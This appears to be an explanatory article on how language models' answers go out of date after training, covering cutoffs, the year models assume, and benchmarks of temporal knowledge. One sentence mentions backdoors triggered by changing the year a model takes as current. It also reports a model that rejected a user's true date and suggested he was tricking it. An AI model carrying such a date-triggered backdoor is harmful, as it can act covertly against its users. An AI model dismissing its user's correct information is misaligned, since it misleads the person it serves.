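# How language models' words stay tied to their referents, or lose them, when the world changes after training

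## What changes after training, and how to describe it

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing that ends at some date, and people then use it for months or years. During that time, officials leave their posts, companies and provinces change their names, and parliaments amend laws. A phrase's referent is the person, organization, place or text it picks out, and an aging model may no longer match phrases with their current referents. It may still pair "the prime minister" with someone who has left office, or describe a law as it stood before the last amendment. Computer scientists measure how often this happens and look for ways to prevent it. Philosophers ask the more basic question of whether a model's words have referents at all.

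The United States attacked Caracas on January 3, 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The version *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, meaning it was trained on no text from after that month, and *Wired* called such answers "expected behavior". The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed this in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it gave the right answer because this time it searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed the earlier answer on the automatic routing that decides which questions need a search.

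That seems right as a verdict on the product. The cutoff still matters because it explains why the model had no information about the raid when no search took place. Perplexity, another chatbot, also denied the raid, but its output added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and the date made that statement true.

Good chatbots don't usually fail this way on news. For Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, researchers asked six commercial chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day, drawn from that day's BBC reporting, for two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 got 95.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7. That news can't have been in the training data, so apart from lucky guesses, the chatbots must have looked the answers up.

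### What training fixes and what a prompt can add

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, which together determine the probability it gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training usually starts from random weights. The training program takes a stretch of text, computes how probable the present weights make each token that actually came next, and then nudges the weights in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. If θ stands for the weights and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens of a text, training lowers the quantity

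$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

This formula has no term for dates. Training on a 2023 article that calls Rishi Sunak the British prime minister adjusts the same weights as training on a 2025 article that gives Keir Starmer that title. Afterward, the model can continue "the British prime minister," with either name, and the likelihood of each depends on the surrounding words. A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights alone.

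Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, and release it. The weights normally stay fixed after that. According to the technology magazine Stuff, this is mostly because a training run takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power and electricity, so companies train in batches and sell each result as a new version. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, has a stated cutoff of December 1, 2025. A model's reliable knowledge often stops somewhat before the stated date, at what researchers call the effective cutoff.

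The prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers, can still change after training. It includes the user's question and the conversation so far, and often instructions from the company running the service, which may give today's date. It can also include documents that a search fetches when the user asks the question, a technique called retrieval. The model computes its next token from both the weights and the prompt, so a news story in the prompt can supply a name that was not in the training data. The effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. A user's correction to a chatbot therefore doesn't carry over to other users' conversations, and products that seem to remember their users mostly do so by saving notes and inserting them into later prompts.

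### Six kinds of change

The simplest change is that a role gets a new holder. A phrase such as "the prime minister of Japan" is a role term, which refers to whoever holds the role at the relevant time. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters and other public media from 18 countries put a common set of news questions to AI assistants. According to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one of these organizations that the Pope was Francis, who had died and been succeeded by Leo XIV. Germany's international broadcaster Deutsche Welle took part, and DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* lists similar errors: assistants named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. In all these cases the office still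 exists and the phrase refers to its current holder, but the assistant named a previous one.

When something is renamed, its old name goes out of date, but what a model learned under that name can still be true. Stalingrad became Volgograd in 1961, for example, and most of what a model has learned about Stalingrad's location or wartime history is also true of Volgograd. The model can apply that knowledge to the new name if something connects the two, such as a sentence in the prompt.

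A change is harder to notice when an old name comes to refer to something new or enlarged, because the words in the question and answer still look current. In 2005 the telephone company SBC Communications bought AT&T Corporation and took over its name, so "AT&T" refers to different companies in an article from 2003 and one from 2007. In July 2025 Vietnam merged two neighboring provinces into Ho Chi Minh City, which kept its name, so an older figure for the city's population describes a smaller place. A model can use every name correctly and still make a mistake by treating what the name referred to before and after the change as the same thing.

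A government can also split, merge or abolish a body. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak broke up Britain's Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and divided its work among three departments, one of which also absorbed the old trade ministry. The question "Who runs the business and energy department?" now has no answer. Naming the last minister would be wrong, and so would naming the head of any one successor, because none of the three is the same department. A good reply has to say that the department no longer exists and explain what became of it.

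A text can change while its title stays the same. In March 2025 the German parliament amended Article 109 of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, so that defense spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts against the limit on borrowing. If a model with a 2024 cutoff is asked about Article 109 and doesn't search, it can draw only on the earlier rule. A reader who checks the citation will find that the article exists and deals with borrowing, but the model's account of the rule will be out of date.

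Finally, a new name may appear after training. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about claims it was about to debunk, including one involving "Number 10 North", a name that came into use in 2026. Grok wrongly treated a Manchester City Council lease notice as evidence that preparations for Number 10 North were under way before Andy Burnham, now prime minister, won his seat in Parliament. It answered correctly after Full Fact published its article. Full Fact did not establish why Grok went wrong. But a model has no old answer to repeat about a new name, only the familiar words in it, and "Number 10" already refers to the prime minister's office in Downing Street.

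### A notation for facts that change

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, treat a fact as a pair: an entity e, such as the United Kingdom, and a relation r, such as head of government. The pair has a history, a list of holders with the dates on which each one's tenure began and ended. The correct answer at time t, written $a^*(e, r, t)$, is the holder whose tenure includes t. Each tenure includes its first day and excludes its last, so a handover day belongs to the newcomer. With τ for a model's cutoff, the fact has drifted for that model if

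$$a^*(e, r, \tau) \neq a^*(e, r, \text{now}).$$

A question's query time is the time it is about, which is the present unless the question indicates otherwise. The correct answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" can therefore change, whereas "Who was the British prime minister in March 2023?" always has the same correct answer.

Britain is a convenient example because it has changed prime ministers often. Sunak took office on October 25, 2022, Starmer on July 5, 2024, and Burnham on July 20, 2026. Burnham is the seventh prime minister in ten years, according to *UK*, Schumacher's (2026) report for Deutsche Welle. Imagine two models. Model A has a cutoff of December 1, 2025, when $a^*$ was Starmer, and Model B has a cutoff of September 1, 2026, when $a^*$ was already Burnham, so the fact has drifted for Model A but not for Model B. Suppose someone asks both models in December 2026 who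 the prime minister is.

| Answer | Model A (cutoff December 2025) | Model B (cutoff September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | Correct, but not from memory of Burnham in office | Correct |
| Keir Starmer | Outdated; correct at the cutoff | Outdated; already wrong at the cutoff |
| Rishi Sunak | Outdated; already wrong at the cutoff | Outdated; already wrong at the cutoff |
| Someone who never held the office | Fabricated | Fabricated |

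"Starmer" is wrong in both columns, but for different reasons. Model A has no record of the handover. Model B's training data extend past the handover, so if it still answers "Starmer", the error must come from how it learned or recalled the newer name, and a later cutoff alone might not help.

Drift is a relation between a model and a date. The British fact had not drifted for Model A on July 19, 2026, but it had on July 20, although the model's weights had not changed. The definition compares only the situation at the model's cutoff with the situation on the given date. For a model with a mid-2020 cutoff, the US presidency has not drifted, because Donald Trump held it then and holds it now. Such a model would name the current president correctly without any information about Joe Biden's term.

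The notation fits role changes best, and Elbadry and colleagues built their data from roughly that sort of relation: head of government, head coach, chair and owner. Their 3,511 questions concern 1,342 facts, and they kept only years in which one holder was in place throughout. Other kinds of change need extra handling. A renaming leaves $a^*$ unchanged but gives the same thing two labels, so scoring answers requires a list of aliases. When a name passes to another body, the same words stand for a different $e$ before and after. An abolished department has no present value of $a^*$, and Elbadry and colleagues left out questions with no recorded holder. For an amended law, the value is a passage of text, so "differs" can mean anything from a corrected comma to a reversal of the rule.

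### Outdated, fabricated, or a change of meaning

An outdated answer was once correct, whereas a fabricated one never was. Elbadry and colleagues give examples of both from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model for which they used a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who was in office at the cutoff; the right answer was Josh Shapiro. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, whom the club had dismissed in 2020, so the answer was already outdated at the cutoff. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named Bilić, which matches no coach in the recorded history.

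That last label is less certain than the other two, because a name may fail to match when Wikidata, the public database behind these histories, is missing a coach or a spelling. Elbadry and colleagues caution that a failed match does not prove the model invented the name. They did find that a simple linear classifier, trained on a model's internal activations at the start of each answer, could distinguish between answers that named a pre-cutoff holder and answers that matched nobody. Given one answer of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 96 percent of the time on average across six models, where chance would be 50 percent.

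Surveys of chatbot errors often do not separate outdated information from invented details. The 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, which included the question about the Pope, found major accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers (EBU, 2025). That figure counts both kinds of error together, so it can't be used to estimate how much newer information would help. The cause of a single answer can also be unclear. In the trial by Full Fact, one of Grok's answers was that Zohran Mamdani was not mayor of New York. This was true until the end of 2025, so the answer is outdated by the definition, which compares an answer with the historical record and does not identify its cause. Showing that old training data produced the answer would take separate evidence, which nobody has provided.

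All of this concerns changes in the world, not in what words mean. A dictionary from 2020 still defines "prime minister" correctly, though a list of British prime ministers from that year is now missing four names. In *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt (2018) draw a related distinction between changes in the stock of meanings, such as "gay" acquiring the sense "homosexual" and largely losing the sense "cheerful", and replacement, where one word takes the place of another. They count both renamings, like Stalingrad's, and changes of role as replacement. That grouping makes sense for searching old archives, where the difficulty is guessing which label a document will use. For a model's answers, renamings and changes of role need to be kept separate, because Stalingrad and Volgograd are the same city, but Starmer and Burnham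 are different men.

It can be hard to separate a new meaning from a new use. Tahmasebi and colleagues give the example of "telephone", once a device for conveying speech and now also one for taking photographs and sending messages. A change of meaning can also make an answer outdated even if the thing described has not changed. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, so "nine" stopped being the right answer to how many planets the solar system has.

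## Where a model's knowledge ends and what year it assumes

Whether a fact has drifted for a model depends on the model's cutoff, τ, which the definition treats as a single day. Developers publish a cutoff day or month, but a model's recall usually declines well before then. The training text also affects which year the model assumes it is when nobody gives one.

### Why recall fades before the cutoff

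Writing about an event goes on for years after it. Suppose people publish $w(s)$ words a day about a change of prime minister, $s$ days after it happens. Training data that end on day τ then contain

$$W = \int_0^{\tau - t} w(s)\, ds$$

words about a handover on day $t$. If the handover came a week before the cutoff, that is a week of news reports. If it came three years before, the total also includes interviews, histories, encyclopedia entries and a great many passing mentions in articles about other things. Each passage nudges the weights a little, so a late event leaves a weaker trace.

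Old text also keeps its original wording, so a collection that ends in 2023 can include a 2013 article that calls London the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The effect on a model's answers can be large. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose public training data run to December 2023. The study prompted the models for the latest holder of 18 recurring titles and offices, including the British prime minister and the Nobel Peace Prize. Before any training on conversations, the models gave the holder as of 2023 for only 4 percent of the prompts. They gave a real but earlier holder for 81 percent and an answer that had never been right for the other 15 percent. These models are small, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones recall recent events much better.

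Web crawls add to the problem. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a page it collected in 2023 may be a decade old or may be a copy of a Wikipedia article as it stood in 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured the consequences. According to the summary in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), it attributed the mismatch between stated and effective cutoffs to old content in Common Crawl and to failures of deduplication, the step in which developers remove repeated texts. That step can miss versions of an article that differ by a few edits. If many older versions remain and only one recent one, the older wording dominates.

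### The dates developers publish

Anthropic publishes two dates for a model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and the date its training data end. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the first as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", which makes it the developer's own estimate of the effective cutoff. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, that date is February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model whose training data run to July 2025. For Claude Fable 5.1 both dates are June 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four models in the company's current lineup.

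OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives March 2026, but warns that in some domains users may find the model's knowledge limited to January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. It doesn't explain the 14-month gap, which would fit a model that Google built on an older base and then trained further on newer text about only some subjects.

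Developers and cloud companies also publish the earliest date on which they may withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a date one year after release for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Amazon makes a similar commitment for OpenAI's model in *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google Cloud will keep Haiku 4.5 available until at least December 7, 2026.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Earliest retirement |
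|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable); July 2025 (training data) | October 15, 2025 | December 7, 2026 (Google Cloud) |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 (both) | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 (Amazon) | September 8, 2027 (Amazon) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 (both) | September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2027 |

Fable 5.1 was about two months out of date at release, and GPT-6 Astra was a little over four. By their earliest retirement dates, they will be 14 and 16 months out of date. The size of this gap depends heavily on which cutoff date is used. Haiku 4.5 was released less than three months after its training data ended, but more than seven months after its reliable knowledge ended.

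Gemini 3.7 Flash was available for a much shorter time. Google made it generally available on August 13, 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026). Eight weeks later it replaced the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash and began sending requests for the old model to the new one (Google, 2026). A program that still requests "gemini-3.7-flash" now gets answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the model's own name has changed its referent.

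### Estimating a cutoff from outside

Some developers publish no cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found none for the models they tested from Amazon, DeepSeek and Mistral. Asking the model is unreliable. Grok 4 gave them a date in late 2023, about a year before the one its developer, xAI, states. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI states.

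Cheng, Marone and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity equals $\exp(L(\theta)/n)$, where $L(\theta)$ is the quantity that training lowers and $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. They collected monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles, computed a model's perplexity on each month's versions, and used the month with the lowest relative perplexity as their estimate of the effective cutoff. If a model's training data mostly contain an article as it stood in 2019, the model will predict the 2019 wording best. The method needs the probability of every token, so outsiders can use it only on models that provide those probabilities, which in practice means open models.

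The method's estimates were close for older models and far off for newer ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared them with the known cutoffs of 13 models, taking eight estimates from *Dated Data* and computing five themselves. For the five models whose data ended in September 2020, the method gave March 2020 every time. For the eight with data into 2023, its estimates were from three to more than five years too early. Llama 3.1 8B has data to December 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia as of May 2019. This means that the Wikipedia text it was trained on is mostly from older versions, not that it has no information about 2022.

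Pęzik and colleagues scored answers instead, which also works on closed models. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand, roughly seven a week. Each question had to concern something nobody could have known before the news reported it, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They told each model to answer briefly or say that it didn't know. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one.

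In date order, the scores form a series $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and an algorithm called PELT looks for places where their average shifts. It chooses the number of breaks $k$ and their positions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ so as to minimize

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} C(y_{b_j+1}, \dots, y_{b_{j+1}}) + \beta k,$$

with $b_0 = 0$ and $b_{k+1} = n$. $C$ measures how uneven the scores are within one stretch, and β is a penalty for each break, so the algorithm adds a break only if it improves the fit by more than β. Nobody has to tell it in advance how many breaks to find.

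Grok 4's knowledge ended almost abruptly. It averaged 1.67 until November 2024, the cutoff xAI states. After two breaks a few weeks apart, refusals had risen from 6.5 to 77 percent of questions. GPT-4o's single break also fell in its stated cutoff month, October 2023. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge ended in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues recorded. The knowledge of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ended six months before its stated cutoff.

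Claude Sonnet 4 had two breaks, nearly two years apart. It averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Its stated cutoff is January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier break may mark the end of a first round of training, after which Anthropic added a smaller selection of later text.

The paper's own results give a reason to doubt that a break marks the end of a phase of training. Of the 35 models it lists, 11, from nine companies, have their first break in one of two weeks in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. A shared cause seems more plausible, perhaps a change in the web text that all of them collect, or in how hard the questions are from that point on. Grok 3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash show no break there, which is evidence against the questions being the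 only cause.

The scoring can also reward a wrong answer that sounds reasonable, although DeepSeek-V3's marks agreed well with those of two human raters on 500 questions. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died (March 2025) could get full marks for replying that he is still alive as of 2025. Refusals are a bigger problem, because the score can't distinguish a model that lacks the answer from one that declines to give it, and developers train some models to decline questions about events after a certain date. GPT-4o declined 99 percent of questions after its break, so the close match with OpenAI's date could be partly due to that training.

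### The year in the verb and the year in the answer

A model's grammar contains another clue to its cutoff. After the words "In 1960 there", a model puts most of its probability on "was" and "were". After "In 2050 there", it favors "will", "is" or "are". Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the year at which the balance tips. If $p_y$ stands for the model's probabilities after "In $y$ there", the year implied by verb tense is

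$$y^* = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}.$$

They call this the associative current year (more plainly, the tense-implied year). They also asked models outright what year it was, using ten differently worded prompts, and averaged the answers to get the declarative current year (the stated year).

Across the 13 base models (models not yet trained on conversations), the tense-implied year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The implied year was correct for four models, too early for eight and too late for one, as one would expect if the training data contains little text from the last months before a cutoff. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, even though OLMo2-7B was off by five years with that prompt.

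The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, because *Dated Data* used it to find which version of a text a model predicts best, and that version can be years older than the end of the data. Still, the verbs are a better starting point for finding out when an open model's data end.

The result held when van Adrichem and colleagues changed the sentences, including some where the verb comes before the year ("The party was fun in 2020"). It did not hold when they replaced the year with an event. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to February 2026, models with training data up to 2023 still preferred the past tense. The models seem to choose the tense from the digits of the year, not from any knowledge of when things happen.

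The two years also arise at different points in training. OLMo 2's initial training, or pre-training, has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on selected, higher-quality text. From the end of the first stage to the end of the second, the tense-implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Counts of which verbs appear alongside which years in the training text moved in the same direction, so the models probably learned the pattern from the text.

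The stated year varied widely throughout pre-training. The average answer ranged from 2011 to 2016 depending on the model and stage, and in one case the answers to the ten prompts had a standard deviation of 15 years. This is unsurprising because a base model continues text, and people have written "the year is" in every year. In the training data, the most common year in the phrase "In [year]" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second.

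The model's answers settled on 2023 only with supervised fine-tuning, the training on sample conversations that follows pre-training. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 to nine of the ten prompts and gave no year for the other. When they added a constant to every year in the examples, the model's answer shifted by the same amount. Fine-tuning therefore makes the answer consistent, and the years in the sample conversations largely determine what it is.

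The two also work differently inside OLMo2-7B. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the model on a sentence containing one year, copied in a small part of its internal activity from a run with another year, and checked whether the verb changed to match. Copying a single direction in that activity, at the last token of the year, was enough to change the verb across many of the model's layers, while copying a random direction had no effect. To study the stated year, they switched off parts of the network one group at a time. The parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question and were often at the first token of the prompt, whatever that token was.

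### Trying to move the year

A developer updating a model's sense of the date would want to change both the year it states and the year its verb tenses imply. Developers usually try to do this with a line in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested "The current year is" followed by every year from 1900 to 2250 on versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The stated year matched the prompt in 50.7 percent of cases for an ordinary fine-tuned version and 94.6 percent for a version whose fine-tuning had included a dated system prompt. But in the second version, the year implied by verb tense matched the prompt in only 1.7 percent of cases.

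That last figure understates how well the prompt worked near the cutoff. There were six hits out of 351, and because the tense-implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, all six must have come from the 12 target years in that range. The prompt therefore worked for about half of those years, though one hit could have occurred even if the implied year had never moved. The experiment is much less discouraging for shifts of a year or two, which matter more in practice than making a chatbot write as if it were 1900.

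Van Adrichem and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned the model on shifted years, using eight target years between 1988 and 2223. The year the model stated was always within a year of the target. The year implied by its use of tense matched exactly only for 2029. It came within three years for 2017 and 2041, but fell back to around 2020 for the most distant targets. The 2041 result is doubtful, because the model's tense probabilities across all years fit that target worse than coin tosses would have.

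They also used two knowledge-editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, which directly change a small part of the weights. ROME made the stated year match all eight targets, but the tense-implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023. MEMIT, aimed at the verbs, brought the tense-implied year within six years of every target and matched five exactly, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. They did not report an edit that combined the two.

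Larger models responded to the system prompt in varied ways. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched.

| Model (parameters) | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) | 100% | 1.1% |
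| Qwen 3.5 (27 billion) | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model is the clearest exception, getting both years right more than half the time. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Gemma did worse than the 12-billion-parameter one on both counts, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma changed its verbs more readily than its answers. These are all open models, small by commercial standards, so the figures may not apply to a model like GPT-6 Astra. The system-prompt tests also didn't check whether a model that accepts a new year names the right officials for that year.

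### Models that reject the true date

Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two users' reports of this problem from late 2025. In September, the software developer Simon Willison asked Nano Banana, an image model from Google, for the key events of December 2024. The reply placed that date in the future, although Google's documentation gave June 2025 as the model's cutoff. In November, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that a model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and that its replies kept suggesting he was tricking it.

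Karpathy was trying an early version of Gemini 3 with its search tool switched off, and the model accepted the date once he switched the tool on. Google's *Gemini models* gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, so almost none of its training text can have come from the year in dispute. Willison's case is odder, because the month he asked about fell before the stated cutoff. The fine-tuning experiments on OLMo 2 suggest an explanation, though only Google could confirm it. If most of the sample conversations Google used for fine-tuning dated from 2023 or early 2024, the model could have learned to treat that period as the present, even if its other training data was more recent.

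Both are single conversations, so they don't show how common the behavior was. Since then, van Adrichem and colleagues have shown that the system prompt can easily change the year some models state. Three of the five Qwen 3.5 models adopted the year in the system prompt every time, whereas the largest Gemma 3, an older model, did so less than a third of the time. The drawback of always adopting the given year is that the model will also adopt a false one. Van Adrichem and colleagues point to earlier work on backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker can trigger by changing the year a model takes to be current.

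Shorter gaps between cutoff and release have also made the mistake less likely in a new model. Gemini 3 Pro came out ten months after its cutoff, near the end of a year its data barely covered. Fable 5.1 came out in the same year its data end, so if it assumed the year of its latest training text, it would still have been right in December 2026. That assumption becomes wrong in January 2027, and Anthropic has committed to keeping the model available for at least eight months after that.

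## How benchmarks measure answers that have gone out of date

To measure how many of a model's answers are wrong today, researchers write benchmarks, which are sets of questions with reference answers. That number can't be worked out from the model's cutoff and the year it assumes. These benchmarks test temporal generalization, meaning how well a model trained on text up to one date handles text and questions from later dates. A model without retrieval can't do this perfectly, because some of the answers didn't exist when its training data ended. Much of the difficulty in designing a benchmark is separating the questions the model couldn't have answered from the ones it could have answered but didn't.

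### What a test has to settle

Every test needs answers with dates showing when they were correct. Wikidata records when many office holders started and left, so a program can turn these records into thousands of questions, but only about relations that volunteers keep up to date. News articles have exact dates but mostly report new events, not changes that replace old facts. People can write questions by hand on any subject, but somebody has to keep updating the answers.

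Successive versions of a Wikipedia page show how its wording changed, but editors revise pages for many reasons. *TemporalWiki* (2022), a benchmark that compares consecutive snapshots of Wikipedia and Wikidata, notes that not every update reflects a change in the world. In *CHEW*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) tried to separate real changes from rewording. In one of their pairs, the page on the footballer Andrés Iniesta has him at Barcelona in January 2017 and at the Japanese club Vissel Kobe in a later version, which counts as a change. An edit that adds the exact day a hearing aid was introduced in 1952 does not count as one.

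Questions also differ in whether they specify a date. If they do, their reference answers never need updating. Questions without a date are closer to what users ask, and they test whether the model gives the current answer without being told which date is meant.

Benchmarks can use unchanged facts as controls. If a model gets 40 percent of the changed facts right, the cause may be the change or the model's weakness on that type of question, and only its score on similar unchanged facts can show which. Scoring outdated answers separately from fabricated ones also helps. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) compared ten earlier benchmarks on these points. Four use unchanged facts as controls throughout, three score the old answer separately, and only two do both. One of the two is EvolvingQA, introduced in *Carpe Diem* (2023). It uses Wikipedia snapshots from February to August 2023 and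 has 23,283 questions on edited facts and 49,504 on unchanged ones.

Comparing models with different cutoffs is harder. If $d$ is the share of a benchmark's facts that have drifted for a model, its score is

$$\text{accuracy} = d\,A_{\text{drifted}} + (1 - d)\,A_{\text{other}},$$

where the two $A$ terms are its accuracy on drifted facts and on the rest. Imagine two equally good models, each right on 5 percent of drifted facts and 90 percent of the others. If 30 percent of the facts have drifted for the older model and 10 percent for the newer one, they score 64.5 and 81.5 percent. The 17-point gap is entirely due to their dates.

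One remedy is to work out which facts have changed since each model was trained and report accuracy on those facts separately from accuracy on the rest. Another is to ask only about events after every model's cutoff. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) did this with 200 questions about facts in news articles from November 17 and 18, 2025, plus 200 general questions on the same themes that didn't depend on the articles. The paper notes that earlier text may have hinted at some of the events. For example, a model trained on text announcing a company's November product launch can answer a question about the launch without any news from November.

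### From later text to fresh questions

Early work on temporal generalization tested how well models predicted text rather than how well they answered questions. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou and colleagues trained models on text up to a chosen date and measured their perplexity on later text. The models predicted later text less well, and making them bigger didn't solve the problem. This method works on any dated text, but perplexity averages over every word, so it doesn't separate changes in vocabulary and subject from changes in who holds an office.

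*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) introduced TempLAMA, which tests particular facts. Each item is a short statement with a year and a blank to fill in, such as the club a footballer played for in 2012, and the answers come from Wikidata. The paper looked for ways to add new information during training. Researchers have since used TempLAMA in other ways. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) attached several past versions of the subject's Wikipedia page to each item, so the test measured how well models read documents from different dates instead of what they remembered.

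StreamingQA (Liška and colleagues, 2022) added a date to each question to mark when it is asked. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) recounts how researchers used the benchmark's fourteen years of dated news to compare models relying on their weights alone with models that could consult the articles. But a benchmark like this ends at a fixed date, and developers soon train models on later text.

Kasai and colleagues therefore built RealTime QA (2023) as a series that regularly takes new questions from quizzes on news websites. FreshQA (Vu and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 600 hand-written questions and updated the answers. Its questions range from facts that never change to facts that change often, so the unchanging ones can serve as controls. Both benchmarks depend on continuing human work. RealTime QA yields only about ten questions per release, according to *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown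 and Muresan, 2026), a newer benchmark that automates the process.

### Two tests from 2026

LiveNewsBench replaces its questions every quarter. A program takes major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events and gathers about five news articles on each. GPT-5.1 drafts a question that needs information from more than one article, along with its answer, then answers the question again from the articles. The program discards the question if the two answers disagree. For the main test, one author reviewed the surviving questions until 200 had passed, rejecting about 15 percent. The first release's test questions cover events from November and December 2025, and the release cost about $700 to make.

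Zhang and colleagues tested models on these questions with no internet access, and again with up to five searches and five page visits per question. They also tested models on FreshQA without search. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced most of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models tested.

| Model | FreshQA, no search | FreshQA's fast-changing questions, no search | LiveNewsBench, no search | LiveNewsBench, with search |
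|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | 46.8 | 20.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2 | 47.4 | 21.5 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 42.9 | 13.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 34.4 | 14.0 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8 | 35.7 | 14.0 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 61.0 | 40.9 | 10.0 | 84.5 |

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested answered more than 60 percent of FreshQA from memory, although the benchmark was meant to require current information. The researchers attribute this to fixed questions whose answers change slowly and predictably. On the researchers' own questions, the same models scored between 10 and 21.5 percent without search. Some of their correct answers were educated guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several models correctly named the CIA because of its long history of covert operations abroad.

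DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking came last of the six models without search and first with it, so the scores with and without search measure different things. Scores with search also depend on whether a model can operate the tools. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search requests in the wrong format in 44 percent of samples, an error unrelated to its knowledge of the news. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the test can't distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-4.1.

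LiveNewsBench deliberately leaves out questions whose answers may change, so it measures how well a model can find new information but not how readily the model drops an answer it already has. Zhang and colleagues say they are working on an extension that would cover changing answers.

WikiRecentChanges (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) covers facts whose old answer has been replaced by a new one. According to Phan and Nguyen, it has about 2,400 facts that changed in Wikidata during 2025 and 2,381 that stayed the same, with supporting passages written by the language model Qwen-3-14B. In one version of the test, Wallat and colleagues gave each model the current date and its training cutoff before asking the question, which mostly brought small gains.

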